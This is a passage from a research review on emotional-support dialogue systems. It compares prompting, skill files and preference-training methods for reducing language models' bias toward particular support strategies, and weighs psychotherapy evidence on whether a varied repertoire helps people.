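Xu and colleagues tested the discussion system on 100 ESConv conversations with Qwen2.5-32B. Several methods that had the model reason before choosing a strategy reflected feelings in more than 70% of replies and asked questions in fewer than 5%. With the discussion system, every strategy had a share of more than 3% and none exceeded a third. These limits imply a strategy entropy of at least 2.2 bits for the discussion system and at most about 1.6 bits for those methods. ESConv's supporters had an entropy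 of 2.9 bits in the preliminary test by Kang and colleagues.

The examples seem to have contributed more than the discussion. Removing the ten examples of similar moments changed the mix of strategies most, replacing the group with a single agent changed it less, and removing the initial analysis barely changed it. This agrees with the earlier finding that examples of human support reduce bias. Standard measures of wording would not have shown the effect, because on a common measure the replies overlapped with the human ones almost as much without the examples (14.5) as with them (14.7).

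Three psychology postgraduates preferred the system's replies to those from a plain prompt in 49% of comparisons, and the plain replies in 21%. They preferred the system's replies to those revised after self-criticism in 44% of comparisons, and the revised replies in 21%. The raters saw only single replies, so these results also don't show whether people benefited from the wider mix of strategies over a conversation.

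Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains. The system still asked fewer questions than human supporters, partly because the strategy counts leave out the early turns that it answered directly. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) makes the broader criticism that such systems offer little guidance on how the strategy should change from one turn to the next.

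### Written guidance for models from 2026

The simplest remedy, asking a model to vary its strategies, barely helped when Gong and colleagues had models write whole dialogues, though their prompt also told the models to validate feelings. *ESC-Skills* tests more detailed guidance on several models from 2026. The guidance comes in instruction files, called skills, which a model loads when they seem relevant. Each file describes when to use an approach, what to do and what to avoid.

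Claude Opus drafted 27 skills after labelling how help-seekers responded to different actions in 910 ESConv conversations and 196 failed ones. The researchers then ran 500 simulated conversations to find gaps and mistakes. They kept a new or revised skill only if it did well in further simulations, and ended up with 34.

One skill covers when to change strategy. Under it, the model should not keep reflecting feelings when someone wants advice, and must give a concrete answer to any question such as "Where do I start?" In one ESConv conversation, a person returning to work after two years asks whether "baby steps" are the right idea. Qwen3.6-Plus reflected the person's feelings when it had no guidance and when it had any of four other kinds of guidance. It suggested a next step, as the human supporter had, only when given the tested skills.

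The table compares kinds of guidance for this model. The last three columns come from 100 conversations with simulated help-seekers, whose emotional state has a running score.

| Guidance | Matches the ESConv label (%) | Average emotion score | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 66.4 | 13 | 14 |
| Written by the model itself | 11.5 | 64.9 | 12 | 16 |
| Written by people | 12.1 | 62.2 | 15 | 19 |
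| *ESC-Skills* | 23.6 | 72.1 | 31 | 12 |

Guidance from people did no better than guidance from the model, and both lowered the emotion score. The 27 original skills also lowered it, to 61.1, so detailed advice drawn from human conversations wasn't enough to raise it. The score rose only after the researchers used simulations to select and revise the skills.

That selection also calls for caution because the final test used different help-seeker profiles but the same simulation method. The skills may therefore partly suit the simulator, as the trained planners did. The benefit was also much smaller for some other models. GPT-5.4's emotion score rose from 56.9 to 57.4 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 61.2 to 61.8, with slightly more failures for Claude.

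Human annotators rated replies to 100 ESConv moments slightly higher with the skills. Ratings rose from 4.11 to 4.22 out of 5 for Qwen3.6-Plus and from 4.21 to 4.31 for GPT-5.4. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 gained more, from 3.47 to 3.91.

The researchers report neither *B* nor strategy entropy, so it isn't clear whether the skills widened any model's repertoire. A model could choose the labelled strategy more often because it has picked up a new habit, such as giving advice whenever someone asks a question.

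## Training on ranked alternative replies

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model one good reply to each conversation, but not why another would be worse. If the human supporter asked the student who failed the exam what they feared most, that reply alone doesn't show the model that naming the student's fear would also have been reasonable, while telling them to cheer up would not. A ranked pair adds a comparison by showing the model two replies to the same message and marking one as better.

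Methods that use such comparisons differ mainly in where the worse reply comes from, and in who or what decides that it is worse.

### Growing a tree of conversations

Zhao and colleagues' method, Chain-of-Strategy Optimization (CSO), starts with 100 dialogues from ExTES and explores possible continuations with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which GDP-Zero also uses. Each node in the tree holds a strategy, the supporter's reply and the help-seeker's answer. Siblings are nodes with different strategies at the same point in the conversation.

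GPT-4o-mini scores the strategies, writes both sides of the conversation and acts as judge. The search repeats four steps:

1. The program moves down the tree from the first message, choosing a branch at each point, until it reaches a node it can extend.
2. GPT-4o-mini scores how well each strategy fits, from 0 to 10. It then writes a reply using one of them, followed by the help-seeker's answer.
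3. The conversation continues for a few turns, always with the highest-scoring strategy.
4. GPT-4o-mini judges the supporter's replies, and the program updates the average score of every node on the path.

In the first step, the program picks the branch with the highest value of:

*v* + *P* × √(visits to the parent) / (visits to the branch + 1)

Here *v* is the branch's average score so far, and *P* is the strategy's fit score converted to a probability. Suppose the program has visited a parent nine times, including five visits to an affirmation branch with a *v* of 0.6 and a *P* of 0.3. That branch is worth 0.6 + 0.3 × 3/6 = 0.75. An untried branch for sharing information, with a *P* of 0.2, is worth 0 + 0.2 × 3/1 = 0.6, so the program chooses affirmation again. After 16 visits to the parent, ten of them to affirmation, and with *v* still at 0.6, affirmation is worth 0.71 and sharing information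 is worth 0.80, so the program chooses sharing information.

The judge gives each reply 0 to 4 points for empathy (*E*), information (*I*), resemblance to a human (*H*) and strategy (*S*). The reward is:

(*E* + *I* + *H* + 7*S*) / 10 − 3

Strategy makes up 70% of the score. Zhao and colleagues kept complete conversations in which every node averaged above 0.5, which corresponds to 3.5 points out of 4. They paired the nodes in these conversations with siblings that scored below 0.5.

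The 100 dialogues grew to 423 in the resulting dataset, ESC-Pro, and the number of messages rose from 1,613 to 14,383. Of these messages, 3,113 are preferred replies, 8,157 are rejected replies, and the rest are from help-seekers.

The judge's scoring guide disadvantages questions. A reply without suggestions earns only 1 point for information, and full marks for strategy require "numerous" strategies. A reply with fewer than five strategies can earn at most 3 points for strategy, which limits its total to 3.3 and should rule it out. GPT-4o-mini can't have applied this rule strictly, because thousands of replies passed, but the guide still favours replies that do many things at once.

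ESC-Pro also has no label for questions. Zhao and colleagues reduced ExTES's strategies to eight and merged "clarification" into emotional validation. A model can therefore learn from the labels when to validate, but not when to ask a question.

### One turn and its siblings

In an example from ESC-Pro, a woman is separating from her husband after five years of marriage. The supporter has mostly validated her feelings so far. The woman says that moving on feels impossible and asks for advice on how to start healing.

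The preferred reply, labelled "affirmation", is 73 words long. It tells her that healing is possible, recommends looking after herself, seeing loved ones and perhaps finding a therapist, and ends by saying that she is stronger than she realises. One rejected alternative, labelled "collaborative planning", is 20 words long. It offers to break the problem down together and asks what small step she could take that week.

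The preferred reply in this pair uses a different strategy from the rejected one, but it is also more than three times as long and contains more advice, so a model could learn to favor any of these differences. Replies from the search were supposed to be mostly under 25 words, so the preferred reply probably comes from the original ExTES dialogue. Preferred replies are also longer across the whole dataset, averaging 29 words, compared with 23 for rejected replies.

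Another rejected reply has the same wording as the planning reply but is labelled "avoid judgment and criticism". At least one of those labels describes the text poorly, so the rejection of both replies is weak evidence about either strategy. The judge's decision is also debatable. The woman asked for advice, so a question may seem evasive, but a small step she chooses herself may help more than a list of general suggestions.

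### The loss function

DPO turns each pair into a number, the loss, which training tries to reduce:

loss = −ln σ( *β* ln [*p*(better) / *p*₀(better)] − *β* ln [*p*(worse) / *p*₀(worse)] )

Here *p*₀ is a reply's probability before this training and *p* is its probability now. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly changes in probability count. The loss compares how much more likely each reply has become, and is small when the better reply has gained much more than the worse one.

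Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose training makes the affirming reply 1.5 times as likely as before and the planning reply half as likely. With a *β* of 0.5, the value inside σ is 0.5 × ln 3 = 0.55, and the loss falls to 0.46.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies. It would also be 0.46 if the better reply became half as likely and the worse one a sixth as likely, although replies outside the pair would then have become more likely overall. A pair has little further effect once its gap is wide, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

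### Results for three models

Zhao and colleagues compared CSO with supervised fine-tuning on a subset of the same dataset. They trained each model in two ways, changing either all its weights or only a small set of added weights (LoRA). The table shows proficiency (*Q*, higher is better) and preference bias (*B*, lower is better, maximum 2.65).

| Model | Measure | Before training | Fine-tuned, all weights | CSO, all weights | Fine-tuned, LoRA | CSO, LoRA |
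|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | *Q* | 29.8 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 31.3 | 34.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | *B* | 1.18 | 2.65 | 1.11 | 2.65 | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *Q* | 19.8 | 21.7 | 28.8 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *B* | 2.47 | 2.34 | 1.92 | 2.45 | 2.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | *Q* | 31.3 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | *B* | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.23 |

CSO had a higher *Q* than fine-tuning in all six comparisons and a lower bias *B* in five. The exception was Gemma with all weights trained, whose *B* rose to 1.54.

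CSO reduced bias most in LLaMA, but this only returned *B* to about 1.18, its value before fine-tuning raised it to the maximum. That rise may itself reflect only a small change in behaviour, because a single strategy that never "loses" a mismatch is enough to cause it. Qwen was the only model with clearly less bias after CSO than in its untrained version.

The search seems to matter for accuracy but not always for bias. In another version, Zhao and colleagues skipped the search and paired each original reply with one that used a randomly chosen strategy. Training on these random pairs with LoRA gave Gemma a *B* of 1.22 and Qwen a *B* of 2.19, close to their results with searched pairs. LLaMA's *B* stayed at 2.65. All three models had a lower *Q* than with searched pairs, though Qwen's was only 0.3 lower.

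Direct comparison between replies may not be essential either. Zhao and colleagues also tried KTO, a method that learns from replies marked good or bad without pairing them. When all weights were trained, KTO gave a lower *B* than DPO for all three models (0.88 for LLaMA, 1.56 for Qwen and 0.81 for Gemma). Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing a model bad replies, whether or not each is paired with a better one.

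Three crowdworkers checked the work on samples of 100. They agreed with the judge's ranking of strategy in 61% of pairs and disagreed in 15%, with the rest tied. On empathy, they preferred the judge's choice in 46% of pairs and the rejected reply in 33%. They also found CSO's replies more satisfying than the fine-tuned model's in 62% of comparisons and less satisfying in 19%.

### Separating strategy from wording

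The affirming and planning replies differ in both strategy and wording, so a model can't tell which difference made one better. *DecoupledESC* treats this as the main weakness of joint training. The problem is visible in the loss. A model that names a strategy and then writes a reply gives the whole sequence this probability:

*p*(strategy) × *p*(reply, given the strategy)

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the value inside σ has one part for strategy and one for wording, and training can reduce the loss through either. A strategy's name has a few tokens and a reply may have a hundred, so a model could fit the preferences in many pairs by changing its wording while still choosing the same strategies.

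If both replies use the same strategy, the strategy part cancels out completely. For example, if two replies both ask the student a question, one kindly and one bluntly, the pair gives no direct information about whether asking a question was the right move. *DecoupledESC* argues that the effect is worse than this, and that the model learns to avoid a good strategy because the reply was badly written. That could happen only indirectly, through the weights that produce both the strategy and the wording.

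An experiment supports the general concern. Models trained on pairs of replies that used the same strategy but different wording were more biased than models trained on pairs in which the rejected reply was worse in both strategy and wording.

The remedy is to train two models. A planner chooses the strategy, and a separate writer puts it into words. Each goes through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on its own pairs, which come from mistakes that fine-tuned models made on ESConv. A language model sorts the mistakes using examples that three psychologists had annotated:

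- If the model chose an unsuitable strategy, the planner gets a pair consisting of the human supporter's strategy and the model's.
- If the strategy was right but the reply lacked empathy, tried to change the person's mood too early or sounded like a template, the writer gets a pair consisting of the human reply and the model's.

This produced 21,370 pairs for planners and 11,887 for writers. About a third of the rejected replies in the writers' pairs were included because they sounded like a template.

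The table compares joint and separate training on ESConv.

| Measure | One model, fine-tuned | One model, after DPO | Two models, fine-tuned | Two models, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *B*, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| *B*, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| *Q*, Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3 | 19.0 | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| *Q*, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 20.0 | 19.9 | 21.4 | 22.9 |

DPO improved both measures for the separate models but not for the joint ones. The gains were small compared with those from ordinary fine-tuning, which had already cut the joint models' bias from 2.17 to 0.31 for Qwen and from 1.03 to 0.26 for LLaMA. The training and test data were random parts of ESConv, so a model that copied the dataset's usual mix of strategies would score well on *B*. The models' *Q* was about 22, which means they still usually missed the labelled strategy.

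The remaining bias was towards questions, not reassurance. In four random samples of 500 replies each, a model in the preliminary tests chose questions 512 times, compared with 404 for the human supporters. It chose affirmation 209 times, compared with 327 for the humans. Joint DPO also relied heavily on questions. Preference training that always ranks the human reply higher can evidently push a model towards asking more questions.

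Three psychology experts compared 100 replies from the two LLaMA versions trained with DPO and preferred the separately trained version for fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness. Both versions are still far from good. Only 27% of replies from the separately trained models were free of psychological errors in an automatic check, about 7 percentage points more than with ordinary fine-tuning.

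### Credit for what happens later

A reply that asks a question may offer little comfort itself but help later in the conversation. Comparing replies one at a time can miss this benefit.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Convert Language Model into a Value-based Strategic Planner*, trained a small planner called straQ* to estimate the long-term value of each strategy. It has only a billion weights and guides a larger model that writes the replies. It learns from the rule:

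value of a strategy = reward now + 0.85 × value of the best strategy next turn

Suppose a question to the student earns 3 points now and leads to replies worth 5 points in each of the next two turns. Its value over three turns is 3 + 0.85 × 5 + 0.72 × 5 = 10.9. Reassurance that earns 4 points now but leads to two replies worth 3 points each has a value of 8.7. The planner would choose the question, while a planner that scored only the current turn would choose reassurance.

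Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of reward, both based on existing ESConv conversations. In one version, GPT-4 scored each human reply from 1 to 5. In the other, the supporter's strategy earned +1 and a randomly chosen alternative earned −1. The table compares how well the resulting planners and one with only ordinary fine-tuning chose strategies.

| Planner | *Q* | *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term value, GPT-4's scores | 39.0 | 0.57 |
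| Long-term value, human choices | 43.2 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.0 | 0.69 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did almost as well as long-term value with human choices, and had a lower bias. The high *Q* values therefore don't come from looking ahead.

Raters nevertheless preferred the planner that agreed less with the human supporters. In conversations from the ESConv and EmpatheticDialogues datasets, interns at the researchers' company rated their satisfaction with its replies at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for the version based on human choices and 3.30 for the datasets' original replies. This is further evidence that matching the human supporters' choices is a poor measure of quality.

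GPT-4's scoring may also be a source of bias. Across 14,624 human replies, its average score was 3.54 for questions, 3.76 for affirmation and 3.77 for suggestions. The replies come from different moments, so the questions may actually have been weaker. But if GPT-4 underrates questions, looking ahead won't remove the bias, because GPT-4 also scores the later turns.

*MICA* (2026) also describes a method that gives credit to individual turns. The paper argues that a single score for a whole dialogue is too coarse, and that fine-tuning and preference learning give developers little control over strategy across a long conversation.

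### Choosing in proportion to reward

Training for the highest reward can turn a small lead into a habit. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (February 2026) describes AFlow, a system with a different goal. It also builds a tree of simulated conversations, but it aims to choose each strategy in proportion to the rewards it leads to:

probability of a strategy = total reward of the endings reached through it / total reward of all endings reachable from that point

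If a question leads to one ending worth 0.9 and reassurance leads to one worth 0.8, the model should ask the question 53% of the time. Under the usual reward training with a *β* of 0.1, it would ask the question 73% of the time if both replies were equally likely before training. The difference between these percentages grows quickly as the gap in value widens.

The name comes from picturing reward as a liquid that flows through the tree. The amount entering each point must equal the amount leaving it, and the amount reaching each ending must equal that ending's reward. Training penalises the model for any stretch of a conversation where its probabilities don't match these flows. This lets training credit a question for a good ending several turns later.

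Because the rule adds up endings, a strategy with two endings worth 0.8 gets twice the probability of a strategy with one such ending, even though neither is better. The search determines how many endings each strategy has, so biases in the search can influence the mix of strategies. Training only approximates the rule, using average scores from the search.

The paper also proves a minimum level of variety, but only for whole simulated conversations, which can count as different because of their wording even when they use the same strategies.

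AFlow reached a *Q* of 63.6 on dialogues generated from ESConv, compared with 55.2 for GPT-4o. These figures can't be compared with the values near 22 in *DecoupledESC*, because the test dialogues came from the same kind of search as the training data. AFlow used all eight of its strategies, including clarification, and its mix of strategies changed over the conversation much as the human mix did. Without the flow rule, *Q* fell to 55.1 and the wording became less varied.

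Five annotators with counselling training or experience compared AFlow's replies with GPT-4o's on 100 held-out dialogues. They preferred AFlow's reply overall in 48.5% of comparisons and GPT-4o's in 16.3%.

### Rewarding a change of moves

None of these methods directly rewards a supporter for doing something different from last time. Zhan and colleagues do this with MINT (Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training). A tagging model labels each sentence of a reply with any of the ten tactics from the Reddit studies. The program then compares the reply's mix of tactics, *q*, with that of the previous reply, *p*:

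novelty = Σ *q* ln(*q* / *p*)

The program first adds 0.1 to every count so that unused tactics don't cause a division by zero. Suppose the supporter's last reply to the student was two sentences of validation. Two more sentences of validation would have a novelty of 0, one sentence of validation and one question would score 0.64, and two questions would score 2.03.

Rewarding novelty alone would encourage pointless changes, so Zhan and colleagues added a quality score from a reward model trained on more than 36,000 preference pairs from counselling dialogues. They also tested a reward for breadth, which is higher when a reply's sentences are spread over more tactics.

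They trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, and tested them on 315 supporter turns from 50 conversations. A judge model rated empathy from 1 to 5. The repeat rate is the chance that a tactic in one reply also appears in the next.

| Method | Empathy, 1.7B | Tactics per reply, 1.7B | Repeat rate, 1.7B | Empathy, 4B | Tactics per reply, 4B | Repeat rate, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
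| Plain prompt | 3.60 | 4.5 | 0.51 | 3.75 | 4.7 | 0.57 |
| Prompt listing tactics already used | 3.89 | 3.6 | 0.40 | 3.78 | 4.5 | 0.40 |
| Quality reward | 4.42 | 6.4 | 0.65 | 4.62 | 6.6 | 0.67 |
| Quality and novelty | 4.54 | 5.0 | 0.51 | 4.67 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| Quality and breadth | 3.56 | 8.6 | 0.86 | 3.49 | 8.8 | 0.86 |

Quality rose slightly when the reward included novelty. Rewarding quality alone made the models more repetitive, and adding novelty reversed this, but only the larger model became less repetitive than it was with the plain prompt.

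When rewarded for breadth, the models used almost every tactic in each reply, talked about themselves much more, and showed less empathy than with the plain prompt. Rewarding varied wording didn't help either, since the models still repeated tactics in 57–63% of cases.

The repeat rate depends heavily on how many tactics each reply contains. A supporter who picked an average of 4.7 of the ten tactics at random for each reply would have a repeat rate of 0.47. The larger model's rate of 0.42 is lower, so it learned to avoid repeating itself. The smaller model's rate of 0.51 is about what chance would produce with 5.0 tactics per reply.

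Listing the tactics already used in a prompt reduced repetition at least as much as training did, lowering the rate to 0.40 in both models, but it improved empathy much less.

The quality reward had the largest effect on how the models invited people to talk. On a five-point scale for encouraging the person to elaborate, it raised the 4B model's score from 1.64 to 4.85, and adding novelty barely changed this (4.86). Whether preference training makes a model ask less therefore depends on which replies the preferences favour, and here they came from counselling. An average so close to the maximum suggests that the model now invites elaboration almost every time, which could become another overused strategy.

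The judge model's empathy scores may partly reflect reply length. It gave the human supporters' replies 2.90, lower than any model's, but those replies averaged 21 words, while the trained models' averages ranged from about 150 to 240. The models also wrote each reply after the human supporter's earlier messages, so the test doesn't show whether they would keep varying their tactics in a conversation of their own.

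### Where the rankings come from

Simulated help-seekers and judge models have their own biases, which rankings based on them can pass on to the trained model. The table shows how much each method relies on these simulated help-seekers and judges.

| Method | Help-seeker in training | Source of the ranking or reward | Check by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Three crowdworkers, 100 samples per test |
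| DecoupledESC | People in ESConv | Human reply always preferred; a model selects the errors | Three psychology experts, 100 dialogues |
| straQ* | People in ESConv | GPT-4's scores or human choices | Company interns |
| AFlow | A language model | A language model | Five annotators with counselling experience, 100 dialogues |
| MINT | People who wrote to chatbots | A reward model and a tagging model | None for the trained models' replies |

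CSO is the most exposed to a single model's biases because it uses GPT-4o-mini in every role. The search rarely tries a strategy that GPT-4o-mini rates as unsuitable, and when it does, the same model generates the help-seeker's reaction and scores the result. Some of the variety in ESC-Pro also comes from the prompt, which instructs GPT-4o-mini not to use the same strategy twice in a row.

Using different judges gives only partial protection. AFlow's rewards changed similarly over the conversation when three other judge models scored the same dialogues. But judges from different companies may share a bias, as the close agreement among *HEART*'s judges suggests. The AFlow paper acknowledges that its mathematical guarantees hold only for its own simulator and judge, and don't show that the rewards are valid outside the simulation. Zhu and colleagues' dialogue tests have a similar problem because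 GPT-5 both plays the help-seeker and scores the progress.

Methods that treat the human reply as the preferred one avoid this problem, but they train the model to copy the habits of ESConv's amateur supporters, whose replies ranked last in *HEART*.

Human raters generally liked the trained models' replies, but this doesn't rule out a bias inherited from the judge, because the raters may share its taste for warm, complete replies. To test this directly, researchers could have people rank the alternative replies in ESC-Pro without seeing the judge's scores. They could then train one copy of a model on the human rankings and another on the judge's, and count the strategies each copy uses.

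## Whether a wider repertoire helps the person seeking support

Support can succeed in three ways. Readers may rate the reply highly, the help-seeker may feel better after the conversation, or may cope better or have stronger relationships weeks later. Any of these can happen without the others. A student who has failed an exam might like a reassuring reply, feel no calmer and still not tell their parents.

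Most research on models' strategies measures only the ratings. *HEART*, for example, measures how empathic a reply sounds to a reader, not how supported anyone felt. Liu and colleagues tested their chatbots in live conversations, but asked participants which chatbot they preferred. Evidence on the other two outcomes comes mostly from studies of human supporters and from chatbot trials with other aims.

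### Matching support to need

The main argument for a wide repertoire is that people need different kinds of support. *When support is needed* describes *optimal matching theory* as a dominant view in this field. According to the theory, support helps when its type fits the person's need. A supporter who only reassures may meet the needs of someone in mourning but will fail someone facing eviction who needs information.

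Tests of such theories have had mixed results, as Batenburg and Das (2014) point out in *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*. In their own experiment, 115 people, mostly students, wrote for 15 minutes about a stressful event. Half wrote about their deepest emotions, and the others about the event's consequences, the challenges and opportunities it brought, and how they were coping.

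Participants then received one of two messages, supposedly from another participant, or no message. One message validated their feelings and mentioned a similar experience. The other offered reappraisal by praising how they had dealt with the event and presenting it as something to learn from.

In Batenburg and Das's study, reappraisal worked best for people who had written about their emotions, although the researchers had expected validation to work best. On a five-point scale of negative emotion, these people averaged 1.64 after reappraisal, 2.35 after validation and 2.19 with no message. The difference between the two messages is large, at nearly 0.9 standard deviations, but the difference between validation and no message could be due to chance. For people who had written about consequences and coping, the message made no clear difference.

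Participants rated the two messages almost equally (3.17 out of 5 for reappraisal and 3.21 for validation). Their ratings were almost unrelated to how they felt, so ratings alone would not have revealed the effect.

The experiment doesn't show that reappraisal is generally better than validation. Each group had only about 18 emotional writers, and everyone in a group received the same message whatever they had written. The reappraisal message also contained praise, which would count as affirmation under ESConv's labels.

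Ratings can miss lasting benefits too. *Explaining the Durable Effects of Verbal Person-Centered Supportive Communication* (2016) describes an experiment with 255 pairs of people. The researchers varied how *person-centred* the supporter's messages were, meaning how fully they acknowledged the other person's feelings and point of view. The effects were still present three weeks later, even when the recipient had found the messages unsupportive but the supporter or an observer had not.

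A fall in distress during a conversation is also weak evidence that a strategy works. In *The Effects of Person-Centered Social Support Messages on Recipient Distress over Time* (2021), 281 people talked to a computerised supporter that sent four messages. Distress fell over the conversation whether the messages were high or low in person-centredness, although later messages low in person-centredness did little to reduce it. Some of the relief in ESConv's conversations may likewise have come from simply describing the problem.

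### Responsive counsellors and therapists

Therapists call the ability to adapt to a client's current state *responsiveness*. *Exploring therapeutic responsiveness* describes it as trying to do the right thing at the right time, which requires having more than one strategy to choose from.

In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) looked for signs of responsiveness in thousands of text conversations from a crisis service. The service asked people by text afterwards whether they felt better, the same or worse, and received 15,555 answers, covering 19% of conversations. Among counsellors with enough rated conversations, the researchers compared the 40 most successful with the 40 least successful. The two groups dealt with similar problems.

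The successful counsellors adapted more than the less successful ones. Their language differed more between conversations that ended well and those that ended badly, which suggests they noticed when a conversation was going badly and changed their approach. They also moved on sooner from hearing about the problem and spent longer working on solutions. The table compares how the two groups replied to nearly identical opening accounts of a problem.

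| Feature of the reply | More successful (%) | Less successful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks understanding ("that sounds like...") | 12.6 | 4.1 |
| Asks about suicidal thoughts | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| Thanks the person for getting in touch | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Uses softening words such as "maybe" | 41.4 | 36.8 |

The successful counsellors' replies were also less "templated", but Althoff and colleagues measured this by similarity of wording, so a counsellor could score well by using the same strategy every time with different wording. Checking understanding, the move that most distinguished the successful group, is close to the paraphrasing that models already do in nearly every reply. The study therefore supports tailoring replies to the person more clearly than it supports using many strategies.

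The evidence is also correlational. Successful counsellors may have had other skills that explain both their style and their results. Templated wording differed between the two groups of counsellors, but not significantly between conversations that went well and those that went badly.

Research on psychotherapy provides better evidence that one approach doesn't suit everyone. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* combines 13 controlled studies covering 1,208 patients. Patients high in reactance, who have a strong tendency to resist direction, did better when therapists were less directive, a large effect of 0.79 standard deviations. Patients low in reactance tended to do better with more directive therapists, according to a summary of the same analysis in *Intake Characteristics as Predictors of Psychotherapy Outcome in a Practice Research Network*. A chatbot that gives everyone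 the same amount of advice will therefore probably give some people too much and others too little. However, these studies concern a therapist's style over a course of treatment, not the choice of strategy in a single reply.

The evidence on flexibility within a treatment is mixed. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* cites research in which patients improved more when their therapist used techniques flexibly, including some from outside the planned treatment. But in the study's own data, patients' outcomes varied more between therapists when the treatment was less standardised, possibly because freedom lets some therapists excel and others do harm.

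*Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in outcome between therapies that follow a manual and those that don't. The paper interprets this as support for improvisation, but it could also mean that following a manual usually does no harm.

Counting strategies may also hide the benefits of responsiveness. Suppose one client needs two questions and another needs ten, and a good therapist asks each the right number, so both recover. A researcher who compared the number of questions with recovery would find no relationship, even though the questions mattered. *Training students to become responsive therapists* makes the related point that responsiveness is hard to measure because nobody can specify the right response in advance.

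### Angry and resistant help-seekers

A narrow repertoire is most likely to fail when the person rejects the usual reply. HEART includes 20 dialogues that test this, in which a language model rewrote the help-seeker's messages from ESConv conversations to be hostile. In some dialogues the person was angry from the start, and in others the anger rose gradually, flared suddenly or appeared late. All ended with a very hostile message.

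People more often set a boundary or named the tension, for instance by acknowledging that the help-seeker was frustrated or mistrustful. Models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked in the ordinary dialogues. The leading models had outperformed people in those dialogues but only matched them here.

Twenty dialogues are too few to establish that the leading models lose their advantage when the dialogue is hostile. If each dialogue counted as a single win or loss, the margin of error around an even split would be about 22 percentage points, so either side could be well ahead. HEART describes this part of the work as exploratory. It also reports that every system's overall rating was similar on the hostile and ordinary dialogues, which is hard to reconcile with the leading models losing their advantage.

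The rewriting may also have favoured the human approach. It changed only the help-seeker's messages, so the supporter's earlier messages may seem to ignore the anger, and a reply that finally acknowledges it would stand out. Readers judged these replies too, so the test doesn't show that naming the tension calms anyone down.

### Why a small repertoire might be enough

A few good strategies may suit most situations. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* uses "templated" as a description rather than a criticism, and says that models may have learned an effective set of behaviours.

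Research on the *alliance*, the working relationship between therapist and patient, gives this view some support. Fluckiger (2018) found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome in face-to-face therapy, and almost the same in therapy over the internet. The correlation held across different types of treatment. If warmth and understanding build an alliance, a supporter with only a few warm strategies could provide much of the benefit. But this correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation in outcomes, and patients who are already improving may also like their therapist more. An alliance also usually includes agreement on goals, which is hard to reach without asking questions.

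Some people want only validation. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), one participant valued a conversation that offered no new ideas because it confirmed that they had tried everything they could. Another got "lots of validation" but would have preferred to be challenged.

Self-disclosure may also be wrong for a model because it would have to invent the experience, and there is little evidence that the deception would help. The validating message in Batenburg and Das's experiment contained such an invented experience. Recipients felt slightly closer to the supposed sender, though this difference could be due to chance, and their distress was no lower than with no message.

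Variety can even make support worse if it doesn't respond to the person. Suppose that 80% of help-seekers at a certain point need reassurance and 20% need a question. A supporter who always reassures will be right 80% of the time. One who uses both strategies in those proportions, but at random, will be right less often:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If the labels in a test matched what people needed, the second supporter would have a perfect preference bias (*B*) of zero but help fewer people. A supporter with both strategies must choose the right one more than 80% of the time to do better than one who always reassures.

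That threshold assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose that failing to ask a necessary question does four times as much harm as asking an unnecessary one, perhaps because some of these people are in danger. Among 100 people, constant reassurance would then do 20 × 4 = 80 units of harm. A supporter who was right half the time in both groups would also do 80 units, 40 from unnecessary questions and 40 from missed ones. Above 50% accuracy, the wider repertoire would do less harm than constant reassurance.

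Existing results fit this reasoning. Zhan and colleagues found that rewarding a model for using many tactics in each reply made it less empathic. Kang and colleagues tested a planner that chose strategies to suit the conversation, and it halved the rate of poor replies.

### Weeks of repeated use

A single conversation can't show whether people grow tired of a pattern. The researchers who identified the template expect users to notice it after several conversations, and worry that people will come to expect the same kind of empathy from their friends. They tested neither idea, and they note that a chatbot with memory might adapt to its user.

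There is little direct evidence of boredom. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week trial of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. Eighteen participants dropped out, and the researchers suggest that the chatbot's repetitiveness may have been one reason. Ratings of its empathy and sincerity tended to rise over the weeks while interest tended to fall, but these trends could all be due to chance. People who disliked the chatbot may also have dropped out, which would raise the later ratings.

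*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial of AI that tried to build a relationship with its users. The AI improved users' mood at first, but the effect shrank with repetition. After a month, it had made no measurable difference to their emotional or social health.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran the trial that comes closest to testing a strategy, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 people to one of three chatbots or to no chatbot. One chatbot affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. All three had the same instructions on tone. Participants discussed personal matters with their chatbot every other day for three weeks.

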